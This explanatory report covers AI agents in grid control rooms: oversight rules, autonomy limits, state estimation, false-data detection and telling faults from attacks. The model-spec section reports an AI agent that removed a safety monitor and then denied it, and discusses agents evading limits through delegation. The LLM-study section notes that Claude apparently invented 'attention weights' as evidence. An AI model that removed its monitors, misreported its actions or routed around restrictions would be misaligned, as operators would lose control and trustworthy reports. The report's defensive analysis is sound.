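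In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They do not prohibit it, and they describe how active control should work when owners allow it. They urge caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI system changes control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. For systems that only make recommendations, they suggest putting those recommendations through the company's existing process for approving changes.

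The agencies make a stronger statement about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because the models may be unreliable and may hallucinate. "Safety" here means functional safety, which concerns whether equipment that protects people and property works correctly. The warning therefore applies to a model that decides whether firefighters may enter a burning substation, or whether a line is dead and earthed before a crew touches it, but not to one that summarises alarms. Proposals to switch equipment fall somewhere in between, and a company would need to check each kind separately.

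The guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. It classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them as safety components in the supply of electricity. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of over-relying on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The act doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an agent could act alone within set limits.

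Whether these duties apply to an agent depends on its intended purpose. Under the act's preamble, components meant solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Software that only looks for intruders could therefore fall outside the category. An agent that handles both faults and attacks is likely to protect equipment from dangerous conditions as well, which could make it a safety component, so its owner should take legal advice before assuming that the exemption applies.

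The act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. When the duties start to bind a grid operator depends on the outcome of that proposal, so a company should take the date from the current legal text, not older summaries.

### The case for acting without approval

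Some disturbances develop faster than people can respond. In the last half-minute of the Spanish collapse, nobody could have read a proposal, checked it and approved it. An agent that needs approval for every action is useless in the seconds when a good action would help most.

Grid operators have long let other kinds of automation act without human approval. Relays trip lines, governors adjust generators, and load shedding disconnects whole neighbourhoods. These devices can also do harm, as the protection systems that helped drive the Spanish cascade did. A supporter of autonomous control can fairly ask why a simple device may act without approval, even though it might make things worse, while a controller that takes more of the grid into account has to wait for it.

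Human approval may also protect the grid less than it seems to. An operator who has approved 200 sound proposals in a row probably won't read the next one carefully, and an operator in the middle of an emergency may have no time to read it at all. Even Rodiles Delgado and colleagues, who want people to stay in charge, acknowledge that operators have limited visibility and can attend to only so much at once. They also warn that attackers may automate more of their work, which would make attacks faster and larger in scale. Defenders who stop for approval at every step could then fall further behind.

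Engineers write fixed rules for the situations they foresee, but a grid with many small generators, changeable weather and possible attackers will eventually produce one they didn't. A controller that has learned from a wide range of disturbances may cope with it better than fixed rules would. Eric Veith, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg in Germany, has developed this argument through research on learning agents for power grids. In an approach called adversarial resilience learning, he and his colleagues have two agents compete in a simulated grid. One tries to destabilise the grid and the other tries to keep it stable, so the defender practises on disturbances that no engineer specified.

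Veith makes a strong case for autonomy but does not propose trusting the learned controller by itself. In *Imitation Game* (2024), Veith and colleagues describe work in progress on a hybrid agent that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of existing control methods. They note that learning agents need a fallback, partly because they can lose abilities they once had.

RTE, the French transmission operator, has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants build agents that keep a simulated grid within its limits by switching equipment and adjusting generation. In one 2020 track, agents had to keep the grid running while a simulated opponent disconnected lines. This is fairly direct evidence that software can respond usefully to the loss of a line without knowing whether the loss was malicious. But the simulation advances in five-minute steps,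 and a person could often approve an action in that time, so success shows that an agent can choose actions well, not that it must act without a person.

### How far the disagreement is about time

Much of the dispute disappears once each side has to name an action and a deadline. Both sides accept that a relay trip needed within a tenth of a second shouldn't wait for a person's approval, and that an agent shouldn't open a healthy transmission line on its own when the operator has half an hour to consider it. They also use "latency" to mean different things. CISA and its partners cite it as a reason to limit AI control, because an AI system may be too slow for the process it controls, while supporters of autonomy mean the delay that people add. Both are right, since a language model is too slow for protection and a person is too slow to respond to a voltage cascade.

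That leaves a band between roughly a second and a few minutes, where a learned controller could act in time and a person usually couldn't. A relay trips without anyone approving it at that moment, but an engineer chose its setting beforehand and can say exactly when it will operate. In that sense a person has already approved the trip. With a learned controller, people approve the limits, and the controller chooses within them, possibly in ways nobody can predict. People disagree on principle about whether approving the limits counts as having "the final input", and faster computers won't settle that disagreement.

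The strength of the objection depends on how tight the limits are. If every action inside them is tolerable, including the worst one the agent could choose on false data, then unpredictability matters little. The 20 MW battery can meet that condition, but an agent free to rearrange the lines of a whole region cannot, at least until someone can examine all the combinations it might choose. The two sides could agree on many bounded actions if they argued about the worst case inside the limits instead of about "autonomy". Staged testing would then have to show that the limits hold.

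The Spanish case is also weaker support for autonomy than the 33 seconds make it seem. The trouble had been building since the morning, and operators could have connected more reactors before the cascade started. Ordinary automatic switching could also have connected them, without AI. To recommend more reactors at 12:25, an agent would have needed good judgement but no authority to switch anything.

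Keeping the agent's own authority narrow also makes sense when the cause of an anomaly is unknown, because the actions needed within seconds do not depend on the cause. Actions that do depend on it, such as sending investigators or distrusting all data from a substation, usually allow at least a few minutes for a person to decide. The agent's permissions can therefore be based on measured conditions, such as a frequency below a set value, and never on its own conclusion that an attack is under way. A wrong guess about the cause then cannot disconnect anything by itself.

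### What developers ask of their own models

Many agents run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company will have trained to treat instructions and limits in a certain way. OpenAI describes how it intends its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model that believes opening a breaker would protect the public should still not open it without permission.

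OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section says models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown.

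Several details of OpenAI's updated Model Spec apply directly to a control room. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points to a new note that a model should not evade a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent that may not open a breaker should therefore not ask another agent to open it. Under the Spec, models also should not treat a prediction of what a user would decide as the user's decision, so a grid agent should not count its prediction that the operator would approve as approval. Models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the situation looks like a simulation or a test, which is a useful rule for an agent that receives absurd readings and might otherwise conclude that it is in an exercise.

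OpenAI has weakened one related rule. Mowshowitz notes that the instruction to control and communicate side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. A grid company that depends on this behaviour should state it in its own instructions to the agent. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. If he is right, those examples will be little help to an agent facing an ambiguous anomaly on a power grid.

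Publishing how a model should behave also doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. This is the best argument for putting the important limits in separate software, or in the wiring, where the model can't alter them. Good training reduces how often an agent tries to exceed a limit, but the limit still has to hold when training fails.

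In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for its own models that is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported that Microsoft puts human control above finishing a task and wants a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

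On a grid, this preference is easy to apply to a single command. If the agent cannot reach the operator for approval, it reports that it could not complete the action and leaves the breaker alone, without looking for another account or another route to the equipment. Failure is more complicated when the agent is already controlling something. If it stops while adjusting a battery to correct the grid's frequency, the frequency still needs correcting and the battery needs a fallback. The battery could hold its last output, ramp down to zero or return to conventional automatic control, and the right choice depends on the site. Engineers have to choose the fallback when they grant the permission, because an agent that has just failed can't choose it.

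## Checking whether the measurements can be trusted

Limits on an agent's authority cap the damage it can do, but within those limits it still acts on instrument readings. A large control room receives tens of thousands of readings, and at any moment some are wrong. EMS software has checked readings against one another for decades, and an agent should start from the results.

### Finding the state that fits best

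The state of a grid is the set of voltages at all its buses, the points where lines, generators or customers' supplies connect. Each voltage has a magnitude and a phase angle, which measures how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the others. Given all the voltages and the positions of the breakers, a program can calculate the power flow on every line. Only differences between angles matter, so one bus serves as the reference. A grid of 14 buses therefore has 14 magnitudes and 13 angles to find, or 27 unknowns.

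Grid companies install more meters than they need to find the unknowns, and the surplus lets them check the measurements. In 2003 the new state estimator at PJM, which coordinates the grid across much of the eastern United States, took in data from 46,837 telemetry points, according to FMLink's *New PJM state estimator provides big picture of the transmission grid*. It updated its estimate minute by minute, and PJM used the results to study 3,000 events that might threaten reliability.

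The usual method is weighted least squares. The program starts with a guess at the state, calculates what each meter should read if the guess were right, and compares that with the actual reading. The difference is the residual. The program then adjusts the state to make the following sum as small as possible:

J = sum over all meters of (reading − estimated value)² ÷ (standard deviation of the meter's error)²

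Dividing by the squared standard deviation, or variance, gives precise meters more influence than rough ones.

Engineers also use the smallest J the program can reach as the standard test for bad data. If the meters make only ordinary random errors, this minimum follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) states the rule compactly. Engineers choose how many false alarms they will tolerate and use the distribution to set the threshold. With a 99% threshold, one run in a hundred fails on sound data. An estimator that runs every minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day, so a single failure is a poor reason to alert the security team.

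### One substation and a missing 15 MW

Suppose a substation has one line bringing power in and two lines taking it out (all figures are illustrative). The meter on the incoming line reads 100 MW, and those on the outgoing lines read 60 and 25 MW. The power flowing in must equal the power flowing out, apart from tiny losses, so 15 MW is unaccounted for. Each meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 MW.

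There are only two unknowns, the flows on the outgoing lines, because the incoming flow must be their sum. Three readings minus two unknowns leaves one degree of freedom. The meters are equally precise, so the best fit spreads the mismatch evenly, 5 MW to each, and gives 95 MW in and 65 and 30 MW out. Then:

J = 5²/2² + 5²/2² + 5²/2² = 6.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 = 18.75

The 99% threshold for one degree of freedom is 6.63. Ordinary meter errors would produce a J as large as 18.75 about once in 67,000 runs, so something is almost certainly wrong.

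The test does not show which meter is at fault. The incoming meter could be reading 15 MW too high, or either outgoing meter 15 MW too low, and the data fit all three explanations equally well. All the meters could also be right and the error could be in the EMS's model of the grid, for example if it marks a third outgoing line as disconnected when that line is carrying 15 MW.

Programs usually use the largest normalised residual test to find the bad reading. They divide each residual by its expected standard deviation, given the layout of the meters, and flag the reading with the highest result. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) sets the threshold by the three-sigma rule, so a result above 3 is suspicious. In the substation, all three readings score 4.33, so the test does not single one out.

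A meter at the far end of the second outgoing line can help identify the bad reading. It shows 40 MW arriving (ignoring losses), but the substation's own meter shows only 25 MW leaving. With four readings and two unknowns, J is now 33.75, above the threshold of 9.21. The 25 MW reading scores 5.8, the far-end reading 3.9 and the other two 2.4 each. The program discards the 25 MW reading and estimates again, and the remaining readings agree exactly at 100 MW in and 60 and 40 MW out. If it had discarded the far-end reading instead, the original mismatch would have returned. *Bad Data Analysis*, a technical guide to the method, describes repeating this cycle to remove bad readings one at a time.

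The far-end meter also makes the forgotten third line unlikely, since in that case both ends of the second line should read 25 MW.

Nobody can tell from these numbers why the meter reads 25 MW. The cause could be a loose wire, a scaling factor that someone mistyped during maintenance, a value that stopped updating an hour ago, or sensor spoofing. *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026) lists faults, misconfigurations and malicious actions as things that can compromise a reading, and the same residual check applies to all of them. An agent can reasonably report that the 25 MW meter is probably wrong and that three other meters contradict it, but it needs other evidence to estimate the probability of an attack.

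### What the residual test misses

A test of a large grid can miss an error that is obvious at one substation. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, a manual for utility software, gives an example with 500 degrees of freedom, where the 95% threshold is about 553. Sound data would give a J of about 500 on average. Adding the substation's 18.75 brings the total to about 519, well below the threshold. Oracle therefore describes the chi-square test as "global only" and uses normalised residuals to examine individual readings.

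By contrast, examining readings one at a time raises too many false alarms. With as many readings as PJM had in 2003 and a threshold of 3, roughly 125 sound readings would look suspicious by chance in every run. Operators would soon learn to ignore an agent that reported them all.

The test also depends on surplus readings. Without the incoming meter, the substation would have two readings for two unknowns. The estimate would match both exactly, so every residual would be zero and a 15 MW error would go unnoticed. Discarding a suspect reading leaves fewer readings to check the others against, and discarding too many leaves the estimator unable to calculate the state of that part of the grid. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026) warns that this can happen even when operators have detected an attack, and that physical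 damage in the blind area may then spread before anyone notices.

Sometimes the estimator itself stops being useful. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the state estimator at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, could not assess the grid for most of the period between 12:37 and 15:34. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed a combination of human error and a line trip in a neighbouring area, where a tree had touched the line. MISO therefore lacked one of its main tools for overseeing FirstEnergy for much of the afternoon in which FirstEnergy also lost its alarms.

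Research since 2009 has shown that coordinated false data can pass the chi-square test, and *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) extends the finding to residual-based checks in general. Passing the test means the readings agree with one another, so an agent should not present a pass as proof that the readings are true.

Measurements still need checking when a neural network replaces the estimator. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) reports tests of such a network on a simulated 118-bus grid, with between 10% and 50% of its inputs corrupted. The network's errors grew considerably when it received the corrupted inputs, but stayed low when a separate statistical test found and corrected them first. It makes sense to follow the same order with a language-model agent, so that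 a conventional program checks the data first and the agent receives the results along with the readings.

### Evidence from outside the suspect data

The most direct defence is a second sensor that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Many grids have phasor measurement units (PMUs), which measure voltage, current and their phase angles, and timestamp each value using GPS. According to El Mrabet and Ranganathan, North America has more than 2,500 PMUs, each producing 30 to 60 samples a second, far more than SCADA collects.

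PJM (2020) described a separate state estimator that runs on PMU data. Several layers of checks protect it: each device reports its own condition, PJM allows for planned outages, simple rules catch impossible values, and a comparison with the grid model catches subtler errors. The program drops the signal with the largest residual and repeats the calculation. Agreement between this estimator and the SCADA-based one about a doubtful line is better evidence than agreement among SCADA readings alone.

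A second source helps less the more it has in common with the first. Two screens showing the same meter are only one source, and two meters behind one communications link also count as one for some failures. PMUs also depend on accurate time, and El Mrabet and Ranganathan note that an attacker can falsify it. An agent should therefore keep track of where each value came from.

The agent should also know which values were estimated rather than measured. PJM's list of advantages for its PMU-based estimator includes filling in bad or missing data and always reaching a solution. Operators benefit from the complete picture, but a filled-in value is calculated from other readings, so it can't confirm them. An agent that treats it as a new measurement will be overconfident.

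An agent can also check whether the measurements are physically plausible. Power cannot flow through an open breaker, and a large tank of transformer oil does not heat up by 40 degrees in a second. Some constraints involve many sensors at once. For example, the differences in voltage angle around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that constraints from the grid's loops separated normal from falsified measurements better than methods that learned only from data.

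Engineers should distinguish readings that are physically impossible, such as power flowing through an open breaker, from those that are only unusual, such as a record voltage. An agent should flag both, but it should never delete a reading just because it is unusual. A strict filter might have rejected the sudden loss of generation in the Iberian blackout as unprecedented, even though it was real.

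The oldest check is to ask a technician at the substation to read the meter's own display and look at the breaker. This takes minutes if the site has staff and much longer if someone has to drive there first. A colleague in the owner's control room who confirms "25 MW" may be looking at the same faulty value on another screen, so the caller should ask where the number comes from. The caller should also use a phone number from a list kept outside the suspect system.

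### PJM's steps for bad data from a member

A control room sometimes has to stop relying on part of its data. ReliabilityFirst's *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021), slides from one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability in North America, lists questions for companies about how they recognise stale data, how they tell a data problem from a model problem, and when they can no longer rely on the state estimator. Companies need to answer these questions before they install an agent, or the agent will have to improvise.

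PJM has written down its answer to the last one. It does not own the lines it coordinates, so it depends on readings that its member companies send over data links. PJM (2026) gives the procedure for bad data in Revision 98 of Manual 13, its manual for emergency operations, which took effect on 24 June 2026. The procedure applies when a cyber event at a member company makes the accuracy of PJM's EMS unacceptable, for instance because the state estimator cannot solve or gives questionable results across a wide area. PJM's staff then take these steps:

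1. They verify the accuracy of the EMS results.
2. They troubleshoot the inputs, override incorrect device statuses by hand and tune parameters.
3. They notify support personnel and PJM's Incident Response Team.
4. If appropriate, they switch to alternate data sources or another EMS.
5. If the problem remains, they disable the member's data link and overwrite the bad data with values from the "most recent solved State Estimator solution that is verified as accurate".
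6. They tell the other companies about the condition of the EMS.

If necessary, the shift supervisor also declares conservative operations, which have wider margins. PJM also considers placing staff at selected substations. A member that doubts the data it exchanges with PJM must report this immediately. During the event, it updates PJM on how serious the problem is and how long it will probably last.

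The procedure is in a chapter on sabotage and terrorism, but its first steps are the ordinary troubleshooting a dispatcher would do for a failed computer at the member company. The dispatcher can begin them without knowing whether an intruder is involved. PJM treats a suspicious operation of equipment differently. If a breaker opens unexpectedly, the dispatcher confirms early on with the owner that an unauthorised party operated it, because an intruder may strike again.

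Disabling the link comes late because it removes good readings along with bad ones. For example, if a member sends 2,000 readings and 40 are wrong, cutting the link also removes the 1,960 good ones. If the cause is a broken device, staff can override the 40 and keep the rest. If an intruder may be altering the data, staff can't be sure that only 40 are wrong, so the other 1,960 are less reliable than they seem.

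An agent could help with most of this by comparing sources, listing the readings that disagree and drafting the message to the member. The decision to disable the link should stay with PJM's staff. Disabling it moves no equipment, but it removes some of the data that every later decision depends on, and an agent that could do it alone might cut operators off from that data because of a false alarm.

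### How substituted data ages

The substituted values are right at one moment and become less reliable afterwards. Suppose the last verified solution, from 14:00, shows a line in the member's area carrying 300 MW, with an emergency limit of 400 MW. The EMS calculates that the loss of a neighbouring line would add 80 MW, for a total of 380, which is safe. By 14:40 rising demand has pushed the true flow to 340 MW, and the same loss would now bring it to 420. The EMS still shows 380. (The figures are illustrative.)

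This kind of ageing is gradual, and an operator who knows the usual afternoon pattern can allow for it. Switching, however, makes data out of date immediately. If a line in the member's area trips at 14:01, the substituted data still show it in service, and even a value one minute old is badly wrong.

Old values can also look more reliable than live ones because they all come from a single solved state and fit one another almost perfectly, without the small disagreements of real meters. As the old values age, mismatches appear first at the edge of the member's area, where neighbouring companies still send live readings. A residual test may then flag the live meter as faulty because it disagrees with many frozen values. An agent should treat growing mismatches along that edge as a sign that the substitute values are out of date.

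Weighted least squares is one way to allow for the age of a substituted value. If engineers raise the value's standard deviation from 2 to 10 MW, its weight in the estimate falls to one twenty-fifth of what it was, and nearby live readings count for more. This helps with drift, but not when a breaker has changed position.

PJM's steps set no maximum age for the substitute data, so a company that gives an agent access to such data should set one. Each value should carry the time of the solution it came from, and the agent's permission to act on it should expire when the value passes that age. Substation staff can replace the most important values by reading the instruments and phoning in the results.

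The words "verified as accurate" also matter because false values may have been arriving for some time before anyone noticed, in which case the most recent solution contains them too. Staff may have to go back to an older solution that independent readings support.

### A test of a general-purpose language model

*Large Language Models for Power System Security* (Zaboli, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, could notice bad data that conventional tests miss. The researchers did not retrain Claude, but gave it rules of circuit physics and power-flow results in its prompts, including 30 examples of normal operation, such as open breakers and changed loads. They then presented nine scenarios from a simulated 14-bus grid, a standard test system far smaller than any real transmission network.

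| What the researchers presented | What Claude answered |
|---|---|
| Coordinated false readings at five points | Attack |
| Coordinated false readings at eight points | Attack |
| Stored data in which three loads had become generators | Found all three reversals |
| A falsified layout of the grid | A "stressed" grid whose losses had nearly doubled |
| A genuine open breaker, nothing falsified | The whole grid had split into islands; no attack |
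| A closed breaker marked as open | False data: 56.1 MW cannot flow through an open breaker |
| A control-room display cut into nine pieces | Wrong arrangement at first, right after the researchers added markers |
| A breaker changed to open on the display | Found the change |
| A bus voltage changed on the display from 104% to 102% of nominal | Found the change and suggested only innocent causes |

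Claude found most of the changes, but its explanations were less reliable. It took the falsified layout as real and described a grid under strain. An operator who believed that might have cut flows or started generators to relieve a problem that did not exist. When a breaker had really opened, Claude reported that the entire grid had broken apart, although only the connection between buses 9 and 10 was out and bus 10 still had a route through bus 11. Zaboli and colleagues count this as a success because Claude correctly judged that the case was not an attack, but in a control room the report would be a serious false alarm.

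The study's main claim concerns the first two scenarios, where the chi-square test reportedly missed false readings that Claude caught. The comparison used the wrong threshold. The test grid has 27 unknowns and the researchers used 42 readings, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom and a 95% threshold of about 25. They used 71 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 89.5 because they also counted 29 averages, correlations and other quantities calculated from the same readings. The reported values of J were 42.8 and 67.3. If these were calculated with the study's formula, an ordinary chi-square test would have caught both cases.

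Some of Claude's supporting evidence is also doubtful. Its answer on the eight-point scenario cites "attention weights", which are numbers inside the model that a chatbot cannot look up. Claude probably invented them, and an operator reading the answer under pressure would have had trouble telling them from the real measurements beside them.

In several scenarios Claude also had a clean version of the data to compare with the altered one. This makes false values much easier to spot, but a control room has no clean copy of its live data. Zaboli and colleagues report no error rates, and nine scenarios would be too few to estimate any. They acknowledge that simulated data lack the sensor noise and communication delays of a real grid.

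Language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so Claude's mistakes in the study are weak evidence about what a current model would get wrong. Using a better model would not make the comparison fair. A fair trial would need correctly set conventional tests, many more cases without falsification, and no clean copy to consult. Until someone runs one, the study's most useful result is the open breaker carrying 56.1 MW, which a one-line fixed rule would also catch.

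## Estimating whether the cause is a fault or an attack

If readings show power flowing through an open breaker, at least one of them is wrong, but the cause is still unknown. A program can detect an anomaly with only a model of normal operation and a way to measure departures from it. Finding the cause requires comparing possible explanations, which means knowing what traces each would leave and how often each happens. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, stress this difference because operators who mistake an attack for a fault may make the wrong repair and leave the system open to the attacker.

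### Warning signs in the control room

NERC's *Cyber Intrusion Guide for System Operators* (2023) is voluntary guidance for grid operators who are not security specialists. It lists 18 signs that may warrant a call to the support or security team, and the table shows six of them. The right-hand column adds ordinary engineering examples of innocent causes, which NERC does not pair with its signs.

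| Warning sign | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| Several EMS or SCADA functions fail together, such as alarms, data links and state estimation | A server or power supply that they share |
| Several breakers operate when there is no storm | A wrong relay setting |
| Several readings look wrong while others look normal | One broken remote terminal unit |
| A mouse pointer moves by itself as if performing a task | A colleague giving remote support |
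| Another company calls to check suspicious data it is receiving | A mistake during maintenance |
| A control centre's air conditioning, phones or door controls fail together | A power failure in the building |

NERC says that non-malicious problems can also cause some of these signs, so vigilance will produce false reports. It still advises operators to err on the side of reporting. The 2003 blackout involved no attacker, but anyone who knew that both FirstEnergy's alarms and its reliability coordinator's state estimator had failed would have had good reason to call the security team.

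An agent that reads only grid data could detect the breaker activity and the odd readings but not the mouse pointer or the phone call, so operators need a simple way to report those to it. The list also gives no weights. Estimating the probability of an attack from a sign requires knowing how much more often that sign appears in attacks than in faults, and researchers have tried to learn this in several ways.

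### What physical laws can settle

A real short circuit affects more than one meter. Current surges towards it, voltage sags around it, and the resulting readings must together obey the laws of circuits. Falsified readings often don't, so some methods check whether an event fits a physical model of the grid. Ahsan and colleagues cite one method that plots how frequency and voltage change during a disturbance, and another that tracks the gap between predicted and measured signals. They consider noise the main weakness of these methods, because real signals never follow a model perfectly. Some also assume a grid without losses or need precisely synchronised measurements.

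Checking readings against physical laws can expose false ones, but even with better instruments it cannot reveal intent. If an intruder opens a breaker, the current stops, and every meter shows what it would show if an employee had opened the same breaker by mistake.

### Twelve classifiers and 22 seconds of data

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a physical model. Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, compared 12 classifiers on a simulated microgrid, a small network with its own solar panels and battery. The training recording lasts 22 seconds, with voltage and current sampled 4,800 times a second. It contains normal operation and 17 half-second anomalies, of which 11 are different kinds of short circuit and six are attacks that falsified measurements.

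The researchers trained the classifiers on 80% of the samples and tested them on the other 20%. Eight of the 12 scored above 99%. Then came a new six-second recording with five anomalies, three of them short circuits and two of them attacks. This time a classifier could abstain, and it did so whenever its confidence, averaged over one cycle of the current, fell below 60%. These are the results for half of the classifiers:

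| Classifier | Accuracy in the first test | Share of the new recording it answered | Accuracy on the anomalies it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (best of three) | 99.88% | 98.8% | 99.69% |
| Random forest | 99.88% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Support vector machine | 99.86% | 95.9% | 92.98% |
| Extra trees | 99.69% | 10.8% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 73.54% | 9.9% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 18.47% | 0% | No answers |

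The neural network and the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, tied in the first test. On the new recording, the random forest abstained more than half the time. Its perfect score on the rest is easy to misread because the figures don't show how much of the five anomalies it answered. Normal operation filled five of the six seconds, and the share answered is given only for the whole recording.

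The first test was also easier than it looks, because each anomaly occurs only once in the training recording. The test samples therefore came from the same half-second events as the training samples, often a fraction of a millisecond apart. Abukhousa and colleagues say that balanced classes and the lack of transient noise inflated the early scores, and warn that a change in the grid's layout or operating conditions usually requires retraining. The neural network took about 60 milliseconds to produce a result, which is too slow for a relay but fast enough to advise an operator.

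I would add a doubt about the labels.

In four of the six attacks, a measuring unit reported values that were off by a scaling factor. A technician who mistypes that factor during maintenance would produce the same readings, and the classifier would label the mistake an attack.

Classifiers also depend on receiving all their inputs. *AdaptoNet* (Elias, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that detects disconnected lines on four simulated grids. With complete data, its F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms, was between 89% and 99%. When measurements from the area around the lost line were missing, the score fell below 12% because the network received zeros in their place and couldn't distinguish them from real readings. Adding a second module that also received a list of which values were missing brought the score back above 81%. Communications break down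 in both faults and attacks, so an agent's data feed should mark missing values as missing.

### Adding the computer logs

Ahsan and colleagues combine measurements with records from the computers that handle them. Their method is for software that manages distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. An analyst compares the same measurement at the field instrument, in the network message, and in the control program's log. A tool also traces the measurement through the program's code to the calculations and commands that depend on it.

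The reasoning is simple. If all three copies agree on an abnormal value and the program handles it normally, the equipment has probably failed. If the message differs from the instrument, something changed the value on the way. If the inputs match but a later calculation goes wrong, something interfered with the program. The researchers tried this on five cases:

| True cause | What the records showed | Conclusion |
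|---|---|---|
| Fault | The same abnormal value in all three places | Fault |
| False data | A value in the message and the program about 24% above the instrument's | False data |
| Tampering with the program | Normal inputs, then an unexpected result | Tampering |
| Tampering with the program | Matching but slightly unusual inputs, then an unexpected result | Tampering |
| Fault, while an attacker also altered the message | An abnormal value at the instrument and a different one in the message and the program | False data (counted as wrong) |

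The fourth case best supports using logs, because the inputs were unusual enough to suggest a fault and only the program's later values revealed the tampering.

In the fifth case the equipment had failed, so the study counts "false data" as an error. But someone had also altered the data, so the analyst was half right. The method went wrong because it chose only one cause. An agent should be able to report that a fault and an attack may both be present.

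None of the five cases involves an accidental communications fault. A broken device that garbled a value between the instrument and the network would produce the same mismatch as the second case, so the method would indicate an attack.

The method also needs captured network traffic, program logs and a history of normal values. Spain's investigators found that some companies did not keep such logs. A human analyst still has to pick out the relevant path through the program and draw the final conclusion. Ahsan and colleagues show that the reasoning can work on event sequences they made up themselves, but they report no error rate. They plan a larger benchmark with an industry partner.

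### What simulated attacks can show

Researchers simulate attacks because they have few real ones to study. They can use simulations to check whether two causes leave different traces at all. They can also rule out bad methods with little effort, because a classifier that fails on a clean simulation is unlikely to do better in a substation.

It is much less informative about false alarms in service, which depend on the real mix of events. El Mrabet and Ranganathan report that about 70% of short circuits connect a single phase to ground and only 5% involve all three phases. In the 22-second recording, three of the 11 kinds of short circuit were single-phase and two were three-phase. The share of attacks was even less realistic, at six of the 17 anomalies, or 35%. No grid operator has reported a share close to that.

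The number of separate events also matters. The six-second recording contained three faults. A detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that the rate is below 2%, a tester would need 149 independent faults in a row without a false alarm. Taking thousands of samples from one fault doesn't reduce that number, because they all describe the same event.

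Simulated attacks also include only what the researchers thought of. A real attacker can use a different method, or change methods after learning how a detector works. A high score is therefore evidence that the detector recognises the simulated attacks under the test conditions.

### How CyOTE investigators work through an anomaly

Idaho National Laboratory's *Methodology for Cybersecurity in Operational Technology Environments* (2021) describes a procedure for human investigators. The laboratory developed the procedure, called CyOTE (Cybersecurity for the Operational Technology Environment), with energy companies for the US Department of Energy. Investigators start by assuming that an anomaly is an ordinary failure, then look for enough evidence to reject that assumption.

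Investigators first ask whether the change appeared in the physical equipment, in the computers and networks, or in both. Then they work out what traces it should have left on the other side. If a breaker has opened, either a relay should show that it tripped or a log should contain a command to open, and in both cases SCADA should have recorded an alarm. A missing trace raises new questions, and the investigators repeat the process for each. They draw a diagram that links the traces they found and marks those they expected but did not find.

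An event with matching traces may still be an attack, since an intruder's command may appear in the log like any other. So the investigators also ask which account gave the command, whether anyone intended the change, whether the same thing has happened before, and how the affected devices are connected. The laboratory wants operators, engineers and security analysts to answer these questions together. If no single expert can fully explain an anomaly, the laboratory treats that as a reason to keep investigating.

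The company eventually has to choose between its cybersecurity response and its ordinary maintenance process. Idaho National Laboratory advises companies to decide beforehand how much evidence they need, because certainty is rare and an incident is a bad time to set a standard.

Two of the laboratory's case studies show opposite mistakes. In June 2017, part of the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia shut down after a safety controller failed. Engineers tested the controller, reviewed the plant's logs and concluded that the failure was mechanical. It happened again in August, and a more thorough investigation found unusual network traffic and uncovered an attack.

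The other case comes from a 2020 exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the participants had learnt to expect attacks. A control centre lost contact with a device in a substation. The company's staff followed seven lines of inquiry and ruled out 18 attack techniques before deciding it was a fault. The device's memory was full because one log file had kept growing since a software update failed months earlier. The staff had concentrated on the communications path instead of the device, which probably made the search longer.

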